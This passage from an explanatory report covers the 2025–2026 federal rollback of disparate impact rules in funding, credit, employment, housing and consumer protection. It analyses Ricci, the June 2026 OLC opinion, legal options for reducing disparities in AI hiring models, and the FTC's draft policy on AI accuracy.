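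The Supreme Court has never settled this argument. In *Sandoval* it assumed that the regulations were valid but said they were in "considerable tension" with its other decisions. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), it told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of ambiguous statutes. That decision would have made the old regulations harder to defend, and the same would be true if a future administration tried to restore them.

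The department considered the objection that outcome data can expose subtle intentional discrimination. It answered that investigators and private plaintiffs can still use such data as evidence of intent, and it kept a regulation under which recipients should have racial and ethnic data about their beneficiaries available. It conceded that its approach "would leave some problems unaddressed." It also listed the cost of "conducting an impact analysis" among the burdens of the old regulations, so it treats measuring disparities partly as an expense to avoid.

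The immediate loss of enforcement at the Justice Department is probably small. The department describes its enforcement of these regulations since *Sandoval* as "minimal and sporadic." It made about 21,600 awards worth $19.6 billion over four years, but had just over 100 active Title VI investigations and compliance reviews between fiscal years 2020 and 2024. It does not track how many of those investigations and reviews concerned disparate impact alone.

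The effect on other agencies matters more, because they fund most of the country's schools, hospitals and transit systems. The Justice Department coordinates Title VI policy across the government and expected the other agencies to follow, according to a Labor Department rule reproduced by Bureauify. The Department of Commerce issued a matching rule in April 2026, and the Department of the Interior in May. The Department of Transportation (2026) followed on June 11, and the Labor Department's rule took effect on July 2. The Department of Education (2026) and the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) completed their repeals on July 24.

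School discipline was the Education Department's main example in its announcement. The department said that earlier administrations had found schools in violation "solely because data indicated the school disciplined more minority students." That may be a fair complaint about particular investigations, but it misstates the standard. Under the department's 2014 guidance, a school could defend a discipline policy by showing that it was necessary to meet an important educational goal, and investigators then asked whether a comparably effective alternative existed.

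A hospital might use a model like the one described earlier, which predicts spending and therefore treats Black patients as healthier than they are. Under the old regulations, a patient could complain to HHS, and HHS could press the hospital to justify or replace the model. HHS now needs evidence of intent. It says it will still consider statistical disparities alongside other evidence, but a hospital that bought the model from a vendor probably had no discriminatory purpose. Even keeping the model after learning of the disparity might not prove such a purpose. In a 1979 constitutional case, the Supreme Court held that discriminatory purpose means choosing a policy because of its effect on a group, not merely in spite of it.

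The patient cannot sue for disparate impact under Title VI either, because *Sandoval* ruled out such private suits in 2001. LeadingAge, an association of nonprofit providers of services for older people, concludes in *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations* that people with such claims are "effectively without recourse under Title VI." It adds that the change is limited to Title VI and that other statutes, such as the Fair Housing Act, still recognize disparate impact.

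### Credit

Regulation B had recognized an "effects test" under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act since the 1970s. The CFPB (2026) removed it in a final rule published on April 22, 2026 and effective July 21. According to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*, this was the first time in nearly 50 years that the government had taken the position that the act does not authorize disparate impact liability. The CFPB adopted the rule as it had proposed it in November 2025, although most of the roughly 64,500 comments it received were opposed.

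The CFPB argues that the act's wording does not support these claims. Bankers Compliance's *Disparate Impact Final Rule* quotes the CFPB's criticism that earlier interpretations relied "solely on the legislative history" and did not address whether the text authorized liability. Winthrop & Weinstine's *CFPB Finalizes Rule to Eliminate Disparate Impact from Regulation B* notes that the CFPB also drew on Supreme Court decisions about other antidiscrimination laws. The comparison supports the CFPB's argument because the credit act lacks the kind of phrase the Court relied on in employment and housing cases.

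Supporters of the effects test can reasonably reply that Congress did not remove the test when it amended the credit act in 2010. By then the test had been part of Regulation B for decades. The majority in *Inclusive Communities* gave weight to a similar history in housing, but there is less evidence that Congress approved of the effects test in credit.

The CFPB's rule also narrowed the ban on discouraging applicants on a prohibited basis, which now covers only statements of an intent to discriminate. It also restricted special purpose credit programs, which the act allows lenders to set up for groups that have trouble getting credit. Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) explains that for-profit lenders may no longer use certain protected traits to decide who qualifies for such a program. NCLC, a consumer law organization, argues in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit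 Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* that the change practically eliminates these programs at for-profit lenders.

Bank examiners had stopped looking for disparate impact before the CFPB's rule took effect. Examiners can request a bank's lending data and model documentation without a complaint, so they can find disparities that no borrower could see. In July 2025 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, told its examiners to stop examining for disparate impact. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation removed similar language on disparate impact from its examination manual the next month. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* describes the CFPB's rule as following these cuts to supervision. The CFPB's earlier advice to look for less discriminatory models no longer has a legal basis under the credit act.

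Mortgage lenders get much less relief than other lenders, because the Fair Housing Act also covers home loans. Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026) lists credit cards, car loans, personal loans and some small business credit among the products most affected by the change. Suppose a bank uses one model for both mortgages and car loans, and the model approves 60% of white applicants and 42% of Black applicants for each. A rejected mortgage applicant can bring a disparate impact claim under the Fair Housing Act, but a rejected car loan applicant has only the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which the CFPB now reads as prohibiting only intentional discrimination. State law may fill some of that gap.

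The car buyer can still ask a court to read the act differently, because the CFPB cannot decide what the statute means for private lawsuits. But the act protects a lender that follows an official CFPB rule in good faith, even if a court later strikes the rule down. A lender could argue that this protects it from private disparate impact claims over loans it made after July 21, 2026. That defense would be harder to make for earlier loans, and borrowers generally have five years to sue.

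Two lawsuits challenge the CFPB's rule. After *Loper Bright*, judges must interpret the credit act themselves, without deferring to the old regulation or the new one. If a court holds that the act covers disparate impact, no agency could undo that holding by writing another rule. A procedural victory would help the challengers less, because the CFPB could correct the mistake and readopt the rule. But if the challengers lose on the meaning of the act, private plaintiffs would find it much harder to bring disparate impact claims over credit, even under a later administration that favored such claims.

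### Employment

Congress wrote the outcome standard into Title VII in 1991, so no agency can repeal it, but the EEOC can decline to enforce it. In September 2025 the EEOC told its offices to close pending disparate impact charges by the end of that month. The Justice Department, which handles lawsuits against state and local employers, had already dropped several cases in February 2025, including one over a written test for firefighters in Durham, North Carolina.

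A worker must file a charge with the EEOC before suing under Title VII, but does not need the agency's support. When the EEOC closes a charge, it sends a notice of the right to sue, and the worker then has 90 days to go to court. But the worker loses the agency's investigation, in which the EEOC can demand an employer's hiring records before anyone files a lawsuit. A private plaintiff usually has to sue and survive a motion to dismiss before getting those records. An applicant whom a model rejected may know nothing about how it treated other people, and it is hard to write a convincing complaint without selection rates.

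The Labor Department also used to routinely audit federal contractors' hiring statistics under a 1965 executive order, whether or not anyone had complained. Trump revoked that order in January 2025. That month, the EEOC took down its 2023 guidance on applying the four-fifths rule to hiring software.

In October 2026 the EEOC withdrew its 2012 guidance on screening job applicants with any kind of criminal history, which *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance* (Colvin, 2026) describes as a set of best practices. The guidance warned employers that rejecting everyone with a conviction could have a disparate impact, and advised them to consider how serious the offense was, how long ago it happened and what the job involved. Littler's *EEOC Preparing to Repeal Guidance on Use of Arrest and Criminal Records* reports that the White House budget office had the draft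 rescission by October 6, and the EEOC announced its vote later that month.

The rescission changes the EEOC's advice but not the law. The three factors in the guidance came from a 1975 appeals court decision, which the EEOC cannot withdraw. An employer that sets its software to reject anyone with a criminal record therefore faces much the same risk from private lawsuits as before, but has less official advice on how to avoid them.

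The EEOC has also moved to end the EEO-1 reports after 60 years. In these reports, tens of thousands of private employers state each year how many people they employ in each type of job, by sex and by race or ethnicity. On July 21, 2026, the commissioners voted to publish a proposal to end them, according to Law360's *EEOC Takes Key Step Toward Scrapping Workforce Data Reports*. Morrissette (2026), in *What Isn't Measured Can Be Denied*, an opinion piece defending the reports, gives August 11 as the date of the planned hearing and August 24 as the deadline for comments. The duty to report lasts until the agency adopts a final rule.

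Title VII gives the EEOC wide discretion over which reports to require, so opponents of the repeal can't point to a clear requirement in the statute. EEO-1 reports can't show selection rates, so they mainly help the agency decide which employers to investigate. If Black workers generally make up 30% of warehouse staff in a city but only 5% at one company, an investigator has a reason to ask how that company hires. Without the reports, the EEOC would depend more on complaints, and applicants rarely complain about a screening model they have never seen.

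The Uniform Guidelines, the source of the four-fifths rule, matter more for testing. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that by October 2026 a proposal to rescind them had gone to the White House for review. They stay in effect while the proposal is pending. Four federal agencies adopted them together in 1978, and a repeal by the EEOC alone would cover only its own version.

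The guidelines have never had the force of a statute, because Congress let the EEOC issue procedural regulations under Title VII but not binding rules about what counts as discrimination. Courts have often followed the guidelines because they found them persuasive, beginning with *Griggs*, which relied on an earlier set. If the EEOC rescinds them, judges can still use the four-fifths rule as one piece of evidence, just as they use significance tests that no agency prescribed.

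The duty to keep records of selection by group would be harder to replace, and the majority in *Wards Cove* expected plaintiffs to rely on it. Employers would also lose the guidelines' detailed description of a good validation study. An employer that follows the guidelines has a fair idea of what will satisfy an investigator or a judge. Without them, the two sides would be more likely to use competing experts to argue over method.

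The Office of Legal Counsel's June 2026 opinion supports this retreat with its narrow reading of Title VII, which does not bind the courts.

### Housing

HUD, the federal housing department, has changed its enforcement but has not yet repealed its main disparate impact rule. The rule sets out the three steps of a disparate impact case under the Fair Housing Act and what each side must prove. HUD issued it in 2013, replaced it in 2020 with a version that made claims harder to win, and restored most of the original in 2023.

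On January 14, 2026, HUD (2026) proposed to remove its Fair Housing Act disparate impact rule and leave the subject to the courts. It had earlier planned to move faster. Consumer Finance Monitor's *HUD Proposes to Remove Its Fair Housing Act Disparate Impact Rule* (2026) quotes a court filing in which HUD said it had sent the White House a draft final rule in August 2025. HUD made the filing in an appeal over the 2023 rule, which a trial court had upheld. In a supplemental notice scheduled for publication on August 10, 2026, HUD (2026) also proposed to remove disparate impact from its Title VI regulations, with 60 days for comments on that addition. HUD has not issued a final rule on either proposal, so both sets of regulations remain in place.

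HUD already gives priority to claims of intentional discrimination and has revoked guidance that it considers inconsistent with the Fair Housing Act, according to the National Apartment Association's *Federal Regulatory Changes Seek to Limit Disparate Impact Liability*. A tenant who complains to HUD about a landlord's screening software is therefore less likely to get help if the complaint is based on the software's effects.

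The tenant can instead go straight to court, without first filing with an agency as a worker must under Title VII, and generally has two years to sue. The Supreme Court's decision in *Inclusive Communities* interprets the statute, so it would remain law after the repeal of HUD's rule. The law firm alert *HUD rescinds disparate impact regulations* (Kelly, 2026) therefore advises housing providers to keep assessing their policies for discriminatory effects.

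Repeal could still lead appeals courts to use different tests for disparate impact in housing, as they did before 2013. Plaintiffs would also lose HUD's support on how good an alternative to a challenged practice has to be, and landlords and insurers could argue more forcefully that it must be equally effective. This could decide the case for a tenant who wants a landlord to replace a screening model with one that is slightly less accurate but much less unequal.

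### Consumer protection

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a general ban on unfair and deceptive business practices. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by the practice's benefits. This test does not mention protected groups or intent, so the FTC could apply it to Rite Aid's facial recognition system, where the injury was a false accusation.

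Regulators had begun to treat discrimination itself as an unfair practice. In 2022 the CFPB, which enforces a ban on unfair practices in consumer finance, told its examiners to look for discrimination as a form of unfairness. A federal judge in Texas rejected the policy in 2023, ruling that Congress had not given the CFPB that power. Trump's 2025 order then directed the FTC and the CFPB to review pending proceedings that relied on disparate impact under laws against unfair practices.

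The FTC Act still bans unfair practices, and the FTC can still act against a model that harms consumers through errors or false advertising. But private individuals cannot sue under the Act, so when the FTC decides not to treat a disparity as unfair, consumers have to rely on state law or on a federal statute for a particular field, such as housing.

### Where each rule stands

| Field | What agencies have removed or stopped doing | What agencies have proposed to remove | What only Congress or the courts can remove |
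|---|---|---|---|
| Programs that receive federal funds | Disparate impact regulations at Justice, Commerce, Interior, Transportation, Labor, Education and HHS | HUD's Title VI disparate impact regulations | Title VI's ban on intentional discrimination |
| Credit | Regulation B's effects test; bank examinations for disparate impact | — | The Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which may or may not cover disparate impact |
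| Employment | EEOC work on disparate impact charges; guidance on criminal records and hiring software | The Uniform Guidelines; EEO-1 reports | Title VII's three-step test and the right of workers to sue |
| Housing | HUD's priority for disparate impact complaints; some HUD guidance | HUD's disparate impact rule | Disparate impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, including private lawsuits |
| Consumer protection | Priority for cases that rely on disparate impact | — | The ban on unfair and deceptive practices, which only the government can enforce under the FTC Act |

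## Is it discrimination to measure and reduce group disparities?

The federal retreat rests partly on a claim that disparate impact law itself leads employers to discriminate. The employer in the worked example, whose model fails the four-fifths rule, could pay for a study showing that the scores predict performance. It could also quietly move eight interviews from people in group A to people in group B. The ratio would rise to 0.80, and rejected applicants would have a weaker case. If the groups are racial, eight people would have lost interviews because of their race, which is disparate treatment.

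The second, equally accurate model described earlier produces the same totals without using anyone's group membership. Swapping the eight interviews is plainly illegal. The dispute is over whether an employer does something similar by picking the second model because of those totals.

### The pressure to hire by the numbers

Critics of disparate impact liability argue that it can push even employers acting in good faith toward quotas. Almost every hiring requirement favors some group, and a small employer can fail the four-fifths rule by chance. Employers cannot be sure a court will accept their justification. Studies and lawsuits are expensive, while adjusting hiring results to reduce a disparity costs almost nothing and is hard to detect. The majority in *Wards Cove* warned that if bare workforce statistics were enough to bring a case, quotas would be the "only practicable option" for many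 employers. Justice Antonin Scalia later wrote that Title VII's disparate impact provisions place "a racial thumb on the scales," because employers must evaluate the racial outcomes of their policies and act on them.

Title VII also protects individuals, so a person rejected to improve a group's selection ratio can still complain of discrimination, even if the final group looks balanced. In *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025), the Supreme Court held that Title VII's ban on disparate treatment protects members of majority and minority groups equally.

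The incentive is real, but nobody has shown how often employers give in to it. On July 1, 2026, EEO Leaders, a group of former EEOC officials, published a reply to the Office of Legal Counsel. According to Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026), they object that the government identified no evidence of employers making race-based decisions under this pressure. Title VII also gives employers a reason not to. It prohibits the swap of eight interviews, and under a separate clause, the act does not require preferential treatment to correct an imbalance. An employer that makes the swap lowers the risk of one lawsuit but raises the risk of another, although the eight applicants might never find out about the swap.

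### Ricci v. DeStefano

The critics' best evidence is a case in which an employer openly gave in to the pressure. In 2003 the city of New Haven, Connecticut, held exams for firefighters seeking promotion. On the lieutenant exam, 25 of 43 white candidates passed (58%), compared with 6 of 19 Black candidates (32%) and 3 of 15 Hispanic candidates (20%). The adverse impact ratios were 0.54 for Black candidates and 0.34 for Hispanic candidates. Under the city's promotion rules, only the ten highest scorers could compete for the eight open lieutenant jobs, and all ten were white. The city feared a disparate impact lawsuit and threw out the results. Eighteen firefighters who had passed, seventeen white and one Hispanic, then sued for disparate treatment.

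In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), five justices ruled for the firefighters. They held that the city had made a decision based on race because it rejected the exam results over the racial makeup of those who passed. An employer may do this only if it has a "strong basis in evidence" to believe that it would otherwise be liable for disparate impact. It does not need proof that it would lose in court, but neither a fear of being sued nor a large racial gap in pass rates is enough. The city would have been liable only if the exams were not job related or if it had refused an equally valid alternative with less impact. The company that wrote the exams had interviewed and observed serving officers to learn what the jobs involved, and the majority found no strong evidence that its work was flawed.

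Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, writing for the four dissenters, argued that the city had good reason to doubt the exams. The written part counted for 60% of the score because a union contract required it, and other cities used simulated emergencies that tested command skills more directly. A Black firefighter with the top score on the oral part of the lieutenant exam later sued the city over the 60% weighting, and in 2011 a federal appeals court let the case proceed. New Haven faced lawsuits from both sides over the same exam, which supports Scalia's complaint about the employer's position.

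*Ricci* was a limited ruling about a city that discarded the results of an exam after firefighters had studied for months and taken it. The majority said that Title VII does not prohibit an employer from considering, before giving a test, how to design it so that people of every race have a fair opportunity. It also declined to decide whether disparate impact liability is constitutional. Justice Scalia, writing only for himself, said that the "war between disparate impact and equal protection" would come sooner or later.

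### The June 2026 opinion

The Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, took up that question at the request of the EEOC's chair, Andrea Lucas. In its opinion of June 9, 2026, the office argues that because the federal government may not discriminate by race, it also may not compel or encourage others to do so, and that disparate impact liability pushes employers to discriminate in this way. Lawyers should avoid a reading of a statute that raises serious constitutional problems if another is "fairly possible," so the office reads Title VII as prohibiting only practices that reflect a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination.

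The argument is weakest where it moves from an incentive to compulsion. Title VII requires an employer to justify a practice or give it up, and the employer can do either without choosing anyone by race. The opinion accuses the EEOC of allowing liability for "disproportionately adverse effects alone." The National Women's Law Center (2026), an advocacy group, replies in an explainer on the opinion that a disparity alone has never been enough, because employers can defend a practice by justifying it. The government answers that the defense protects employers only if they can realistically establish it, so much of the opinion is about how easy that should be.

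The opinion relies on two recent voting cases for its reading of the statute. One of them, *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026), concerned section 2 of the Voting Rights Act, which Congress had amended to prohibit certain discriminatory results. Courts had applied a results test for decades, but the Supreme Court held that the section imposes liability only when the circumstances strongly suggest intentional discrimination. Defenders of disparate impact have reason to worry, because Congress also wrote effects into Title VII, and doing so in section 2 did not prevent the Court from requiring an inference of intent.

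The opinion also quotes *Allen v. Milligan*, a short emergency ruling the Court had issued one week earlier. In the original sentence, reproduced by the legal site Misrule of Law (2026), the Court said it had acted in *Callais* to resolve the tension between "vote-dilution claims" under the Voting Rights Act and "our colorblind Constitution." The opinion replaces the references to voting with "[disparate-impact]" and "[Title VII]." The brackets mark the change, but the altered sentence states the government's conclusion about employment law, which the Court had not reached.

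EEO Leaders argue that *Callais* arose from intentional, race-based redistricting and is no reason to narrow an employment statute. A legislature that sets out to create another majority-Black district has to sort voters by race, while an employer can replace a bad test without knowing any applicant's race. Courts that accept this distinction will find little in *Callais* about hiring, but any that read it as a general rule that effects can only be evidence of intent will probably narrow Title VII too.

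A court may get to decide this question. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Office of Legal Counsel Concludes That Disparate Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a commentary that praises the opinion, predicts that the EEOC will sue companies that made race-conscious decisions to avoid disparate impact claims. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) reports that lawyers and scholars see the opinion as preparation for asking the Supreme Court to revisit *Griggs*. Overruling *Griggs* alone would not end disparate impact claims, because the Court would also have to reinterpret or strike down the text that Congress added to Title VII in 1991.

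### Three limits and the words of the 1991 act

The opinion proposes three limits on disparate impact claims. The first is that a rational business purpose is enough to justify a practice, so an employer would lose only if the practice had "no plausible job-relatedness." To support this reading of "necessity," the opinion cites an 1819 decision in which the Supreme Court said the word often means no more than convenient or useful.

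The 1991 act requires employers to prove that their tests are job related. The opinion's presumption that common tests are job related is hard to reconcile with that requirement, because workers would have to prove that the tests aren't. Under the proposed standard, the Duke Power vice president's belief that tests would improve the workforce would probably have been enough to justify them. EEO Leaders warn that employers could also use AI screening tools without checking them against the requirements of the job. A vendor can nearly always offer a plausible reason why a résumé score might relate to job performance.

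**The second limit is that plaintiffs must prove that the particular practice caused the disparity.** The 1991 act strongly supports the government on this point, since it kept the requirement. The National Women's Law Center also describes a connection between the policy and the disparity as part of the existing test. The disagreement is about when plaintiffs must present facts about causation. The opinion would require these facts in the first complaint, when an applicant rejected by a model rarely has any.

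**The third limit is that an alternative must be equally effective, including in cost.** The opinion inserts the words "an equally effective" in brackets when it describes this part of the statute, because the statute does not contain them. The argument for this limit has some force, since an employer that refuses an alternative with no drawbacks may be hiding a bad motive, while one that refuses a costly alternative probably dislikes the cost. But the argument assumes that the law's purpose is to detect bad motives, which conflicts with *Griggs*.

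Under the opinion, an alternative would also fail whenever its cost or effectiveness is "reasonably debatable." For models, that could eliminate nearly every alternative. The one in the worked example would clearly fail because it was 1.2 points less accurate than the current model. Even a model that matched the current one on 1,000 test cases could be two points worse on new applicants, so an employer could always dispute an alternative's effectiveness.

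### Validation studies, and whom the opinion binds

The opinion concludes that the Uniform Guidelines' rules on validation are unlawful. By its count, an employer that compares test scores with job performance must document 34 essential items, and it mentions a popular 192-page handbook on the rules. A small company could reasonably find this overwhelming, which is a good argument for simplifying the rules but a weak one for presuming that tests work. A company that builds a scoring model has to compare the model's predictions with outcomes anyway, so it already does much of the validation work.

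The opinion also objects that the guidelines bring racial considerations into the evaluation of nearly every practice, because an employer often cannot know whether it needs a validation study until it has measured its practices' effects on each group. The objection is to measurement that the government requires. The opinion still accepts statistics as one kind of evidence of intentional discrimination.

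The Justice Department presented the opinion as protection for employers. Its *Justice Department Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* told businesses that they could use job-related tests "without fear" of violating Title VII merely because outcomes differ. That overstates the opinion's reach. Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* notes that the opinion binds only the EEOC, which asked for it. The National Women's Law Center says it covers all the executive agencies that enforce these laws, but agrees that it cannot change a statute or a court decision. In March 2026 a federal court in California rejected the same office's reading of a different statute, on funding for the CFPB. Employers that drop their safeguards because of the opinion could still lose a private lawsuit.

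Erwin Chemerinsky, a constitutional scholar and law school dean, accused the Justice Department of "gutting the protection for workers." The Federalist's *DOJ Rejects Legal Theory That Pushed Employers Into DEI Quotas* (2026) quotes the remark and replies that intentional discrimination remains illegal. Both can be true, because workers would still be protected from biased managers but would lose most of their protection from hiring tests that don't predict job performance.

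### Five responses to a disparity

An employer or developer worried about a disparity has several options, and their legal risk varies widely. The ratings below are judgments of that risk for race and sex discrimination in private employment. Most of the court decisions behind them concern written tests, so it is uncertain how those decisions apply to trained models.

| Response | How it uses group membership | Legal position |
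|---|---|---|
| Measuring outcomes by group | To count results | Well supported |
| Dropping a proxy | To decide which input to remove for everyone | Well supported if the input does not help predict performance |
| Choosing among equally accurate models | To compare finished models | Probably lawful before the model is in use |
| Constraining training by group | To shape the scoring rule | Unsettled and risky |
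| Setting different cutoffs | To decide each person's result | Title VII prohibits it for employment tests |

**Measuring outcomes by group** does not change anyone's result. The Uniform Guidelines call for it, and employers need it to comply with the ban on disparate treatment. Researchers had to compare groups to find that some language models favored Black or female candidates. The lawyers and economists interviewed by Bloomberg Government advise employers to keep monitoring their hiring tools. One economist reported growing interest in analyses that look for harm to white men. The main legal risk is that plaintiffs may obtain the results and ask why the employer did nothing about them.

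**Dropping a proxy** applies the same rule to everyone. Suppose the parcel company finds that its model uses the side of the city where an applicant lives, which has no connection to how well a dispatcher works. Removing this input eliminates an arbitrary barrier, which is a proper aim of disparate impact law even under the June 2026 opinion. The company takes more risk if the input does predict performance and the company removes it only to change the racial make-up of its hires. According to the opinion, even race-neutral actions are intentional discrimination when their purpose is to alter "racial balance."

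The opinion supports that assertion partly by citing Justice Samuel Alito's dissent in *Coalition for TJ v. Fairfax County School Board*. In that case, parents challenged a selective public high school in Virginia that had dropped its entrance exam and reserved places for top students from every middle school. They argued that the school board wanted fewer Asian American students. A federal appeals court upheld the policy in 2023, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case the next year, over Alito's dissent. Existing case law therefore favors neutral changes, but the Supreme Court has not settled the question.

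**Choosing among equally accurate models** has a close precedent. In *Hayden v. County of Nassau* (1999), Nassau County, New York, gave police applicants a long exam and then chose which parts to count, looking for a combination that predicted performance but disadvantaged Black applicants less. A federal appeals court upheld the exam because the county scored everyone the same way, and it held that wanting to reduce a disparity is different from wanting to harm another group. But the county chose the parts after applicants had taken the exam, and *Ricci* may have made that riskier. An employer is safer if it picks its model before scoring real applicants.

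The government's own position also implies that this choice is lawful. Under the opinion's third limit, an employer's refusal to adopt an equally effective alternative can support an inference of intentional discrimination. The law could not sensibly punish an employer for refusing to do something illegal. The opinion does not explain how this limit fits with its claim about race-neutral actions that aim to alter racial balance.

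Replacing a model already in use is harder to classify. In *Accountable Algorithms* (2017), Joshua Kroll and colleagues warned that *Ricci* might limit corrections made after a model has produced its results. Pauline Kim replied in *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination* (2017) that the law allows an employer to audit a model and improve it for future applicants. Kim's view seems better, because the New Haven firefighters in *Ricci* had a stake in scores they had already earned, and future applicants have no such stake in the old model's scores. An employer that wants to rescore people it has already ranked needs a strong basis in evidence. Finding an equally accurate model with a smaller disparity could help provide that basis, because a plaintiff would need such a model at step three.

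**Constraining training by group** means telling the software to reduce the disparity while it learns. A common method has the software minimize:

prediction error + λ × (gap between the groups' average scores)²

The developer chooses λ, the weight on the gap between groups. The finished model does not need an applicant's group as an input, but the group labels used in training have influenced every score.

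Suppose the parcel company's model uses the result of a dispatching exercise, on which white applicants average 60 and Black applicants 54. As before, 80% of white applicants live in the north of the city and 80% of Black applicants in the south. Ordinary training would ignore where applicants live, because it does not predict performance. If the developer requires both groups to have the same average score, the software could close the gap by giving everyone in the south 10 extra points. Black applicants would gain 8 points on average and white applicants 2, so both groups would average 62. The extra points would go to white applicants in the south but not to Black applicants in the north.

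The bonus exists only because more Black applicants live in the south. A developer could still call the rule neutral, since two neighbors with the same exercise result would get the same score. Zachary Lipton, Alexandra Chouldechova and Julian McAuley demonstrated side effects like this bonus in *Does Mitigating ML's Impact Disparity Require Treatment Disparity?* (2018). In one of their examples, a constrained hiring model rewarded long hair, which helped long-haired men and hurt short-haired women.

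Legal scholars have defended some of these methods. Jason Bent concluded in *Is Algorithmic Affirmative Action Legal?* (2020) that the law leaves room for them, partly because the Supreme Court had allowed some voluntary affirmative action plans in 1979 and 1987. Those decisions still stand, but the Court has since become much more hostile to racial preferences, and the EEOC withdrew its guidance on affirmative action plans on June 30, 2026. A developer has a better defense if the constraint corrects a known error, such as managers' unfair rejections in the training data, because the correction makes the model better at predicting who can do the job.

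**Setting different cutoffs** is the response that Title VII addresses most directly. Under a provision Congress added in 1991, employers may not use different cutoffs for, or "otherwise alter the results of," employment-related tests on the basis of a protected trait. The provision also banned race-norming, which the U.S. Employment Service had practiced in the 1980s by reporting some aptitude scores as percentiles within the applicant's own racial group.

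In the earlier example of two score distributions, an employer selecting 30% of each group would need cutoffs of about 67.9 for group A and 63.7 for group B. A person who scored 65 would get an interview if they were in group B but not if they were in group A. Congress prohibited using different cutoffs in this way, even if the employer is trying to avoid a disparate impact claim. Courts have yet to decide whether every AI score counts as a "test" under this prohibition, but an employer gains little by arguing that its model's score does not, because the ordinary ban on disparate treatment would still apply.

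The ban also affects methods that look neutral. In a 2001 case about Chicago firefighters, Judge Richard Posner allowed the city to treat close scores as ties, but added that this would be illegal race-norming if the city did it to make Black candidates' scores look higher. A court could apply the same reasoning to a training constraint. Lipton and colleagues showed that separate cutoffs reduce a disparity with the least loss of accuracy, so a developer that must avoid them to comply with the law may have to accept a less accurate model for the same reduction.

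### Can reducing a disparity deceive customers?

A developer that reduces disparities may also face a consumer protection claim. On July 1, 2026, the FTC released a draft policy statement on the "suppression of accuracy" in AI systems, after President Trump ordered the agency to address state laws that require changes to "truthful outputs." In its announcement, the FTC (2026) said that companies could be deceiving consumers if they distort outputs to achieve "undisclosed ideological objectives."

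According to Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Preemption* (2026), the draft is based on the FTC's belief that AI companies have promised, openly or by implication, that their systems try to achieve users' goals accurately. A company may therefore deceive people if it deliberately steers outputs toward a goal that users did not request and would not expect. Ordinary mistakes do not count as deception. Spencer Fane's *FTC Proposes New Policy on AI Accuracy* adds that the FTC accepts that systems balance many goals, such as brevity and relevance, and that users may ask for inaccurate output, as in fiction.

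A company can avoid the problem by disclosing what it does, but the disclosure must change what customers expect, and a line in the terms of service may not be enough. Complying with a state law does not excuse deception, and the draft suggests that federal law overrides state laws that require deception. Its main example is Colorado's AI law, an earlier version of which had already drawn a federal lawsuit, as Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026) recounts.

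The theory fits some kinds of mitigation much better than others. Suppose a vendor advertises a hiring model as the most accurate it can build, but secretly constrains training to reduce group disparities and loses 1.2 points of accuracy. An employer that wanted the best predictions would have a fair complaint. If the vendor discloses the tradeoff or the employer asks for it, the vendor has misled nobody. The theory is also much weaker when the vendor picks the fairer of two equally accurate models, because the employer loses no accuracy.

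That argument is even weaker when the training data are wrong. If a vendor corrects for records made by biased managers, its model will appear less accurate when the FTC checks it against those records, even though it now predicts real ability better. Arnold & Porter expects companies to complain that the draft does not clearly define "accuracy." ZwillGen's *Truth Isn't a Factory Setting* (2026) argues that the FTC misunderstands both the term and how companies build AI systems.

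Civil rights groups dispute the FTC's evidence about customers. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law (2026) points out that the draft cites no case in which complying with a civil rights law or an AI law deceived anyone. The FTC does cite a finding that people accept AI answers without checking them more than 90% of the time. The National Fair Housing Alliance (2026) traced this figure to a study in which the AI company Anthropic examined one week of conversations with one system. The researchers could see only whether people questioned an answer in the same conversation, and noted that users might check answers elsewhere. The figure is therefore poor evidence that people trust the answers, and it doesn't show what an employer expects from a hiring model.

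The ACLU (2026) argues that customers reasonably expect AI systems to obey discrimination law. It notes that, under the draft, consumers would not expect content that the First Amendment clearly does not protect. The ACLU distinguishes a chatbot's answers, which may involve protected editorial choices, from decisions about jobs or loans, which governments can regulate as conduct. On this view, the FTC would threaten free speech by policing the opinions in a chatbot's answers, and would misread civil rights law by treating a fair hiring decision as a false statement. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objects in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal* (Noble and Tsukayama, 2026) that the government may not make itself "the arbiter of truth." The FTC could answer that it targets only misleading commercial claims, which the First Amendment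 does not protect.

The claim that federal law overrides state law is also doubtful. A company can usually obey a state discrimination law and tell its customers so, which removes the conflict. The National Fair Housing Alliance cites court decisions that let state consumer laws operate alongside the FTC Act. The FTC might respond that state laws still obstruct its work by pressuring companies to make changes that are hard to disclose fully.

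The FTC already has a more established way to apply deception law to bias. It accused IntelliVision, which makes facial recognition software, of claiming without adequate evidence that its product was free of racial and gender bias, and the case ended in a settlement in January 2025. Whatever happens to the draft, a vendor that wants to advertise its model as fair therefore has a reason to measure disparities first.

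Comments on the draft closed on July 31, 2026, and the FTC had not published a final version by early October. BCLP's *Ctrl Alt Deceive* (2026) describes a policy statement as normally the least binding form of agency guidance, so even a final version would have limited legal force. To penalize a developer for reducing a disparity, the FTC would still have to prove that the developer misled customers about something that mattered to them.

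## What do states, private lawsuits and foreign law still require?

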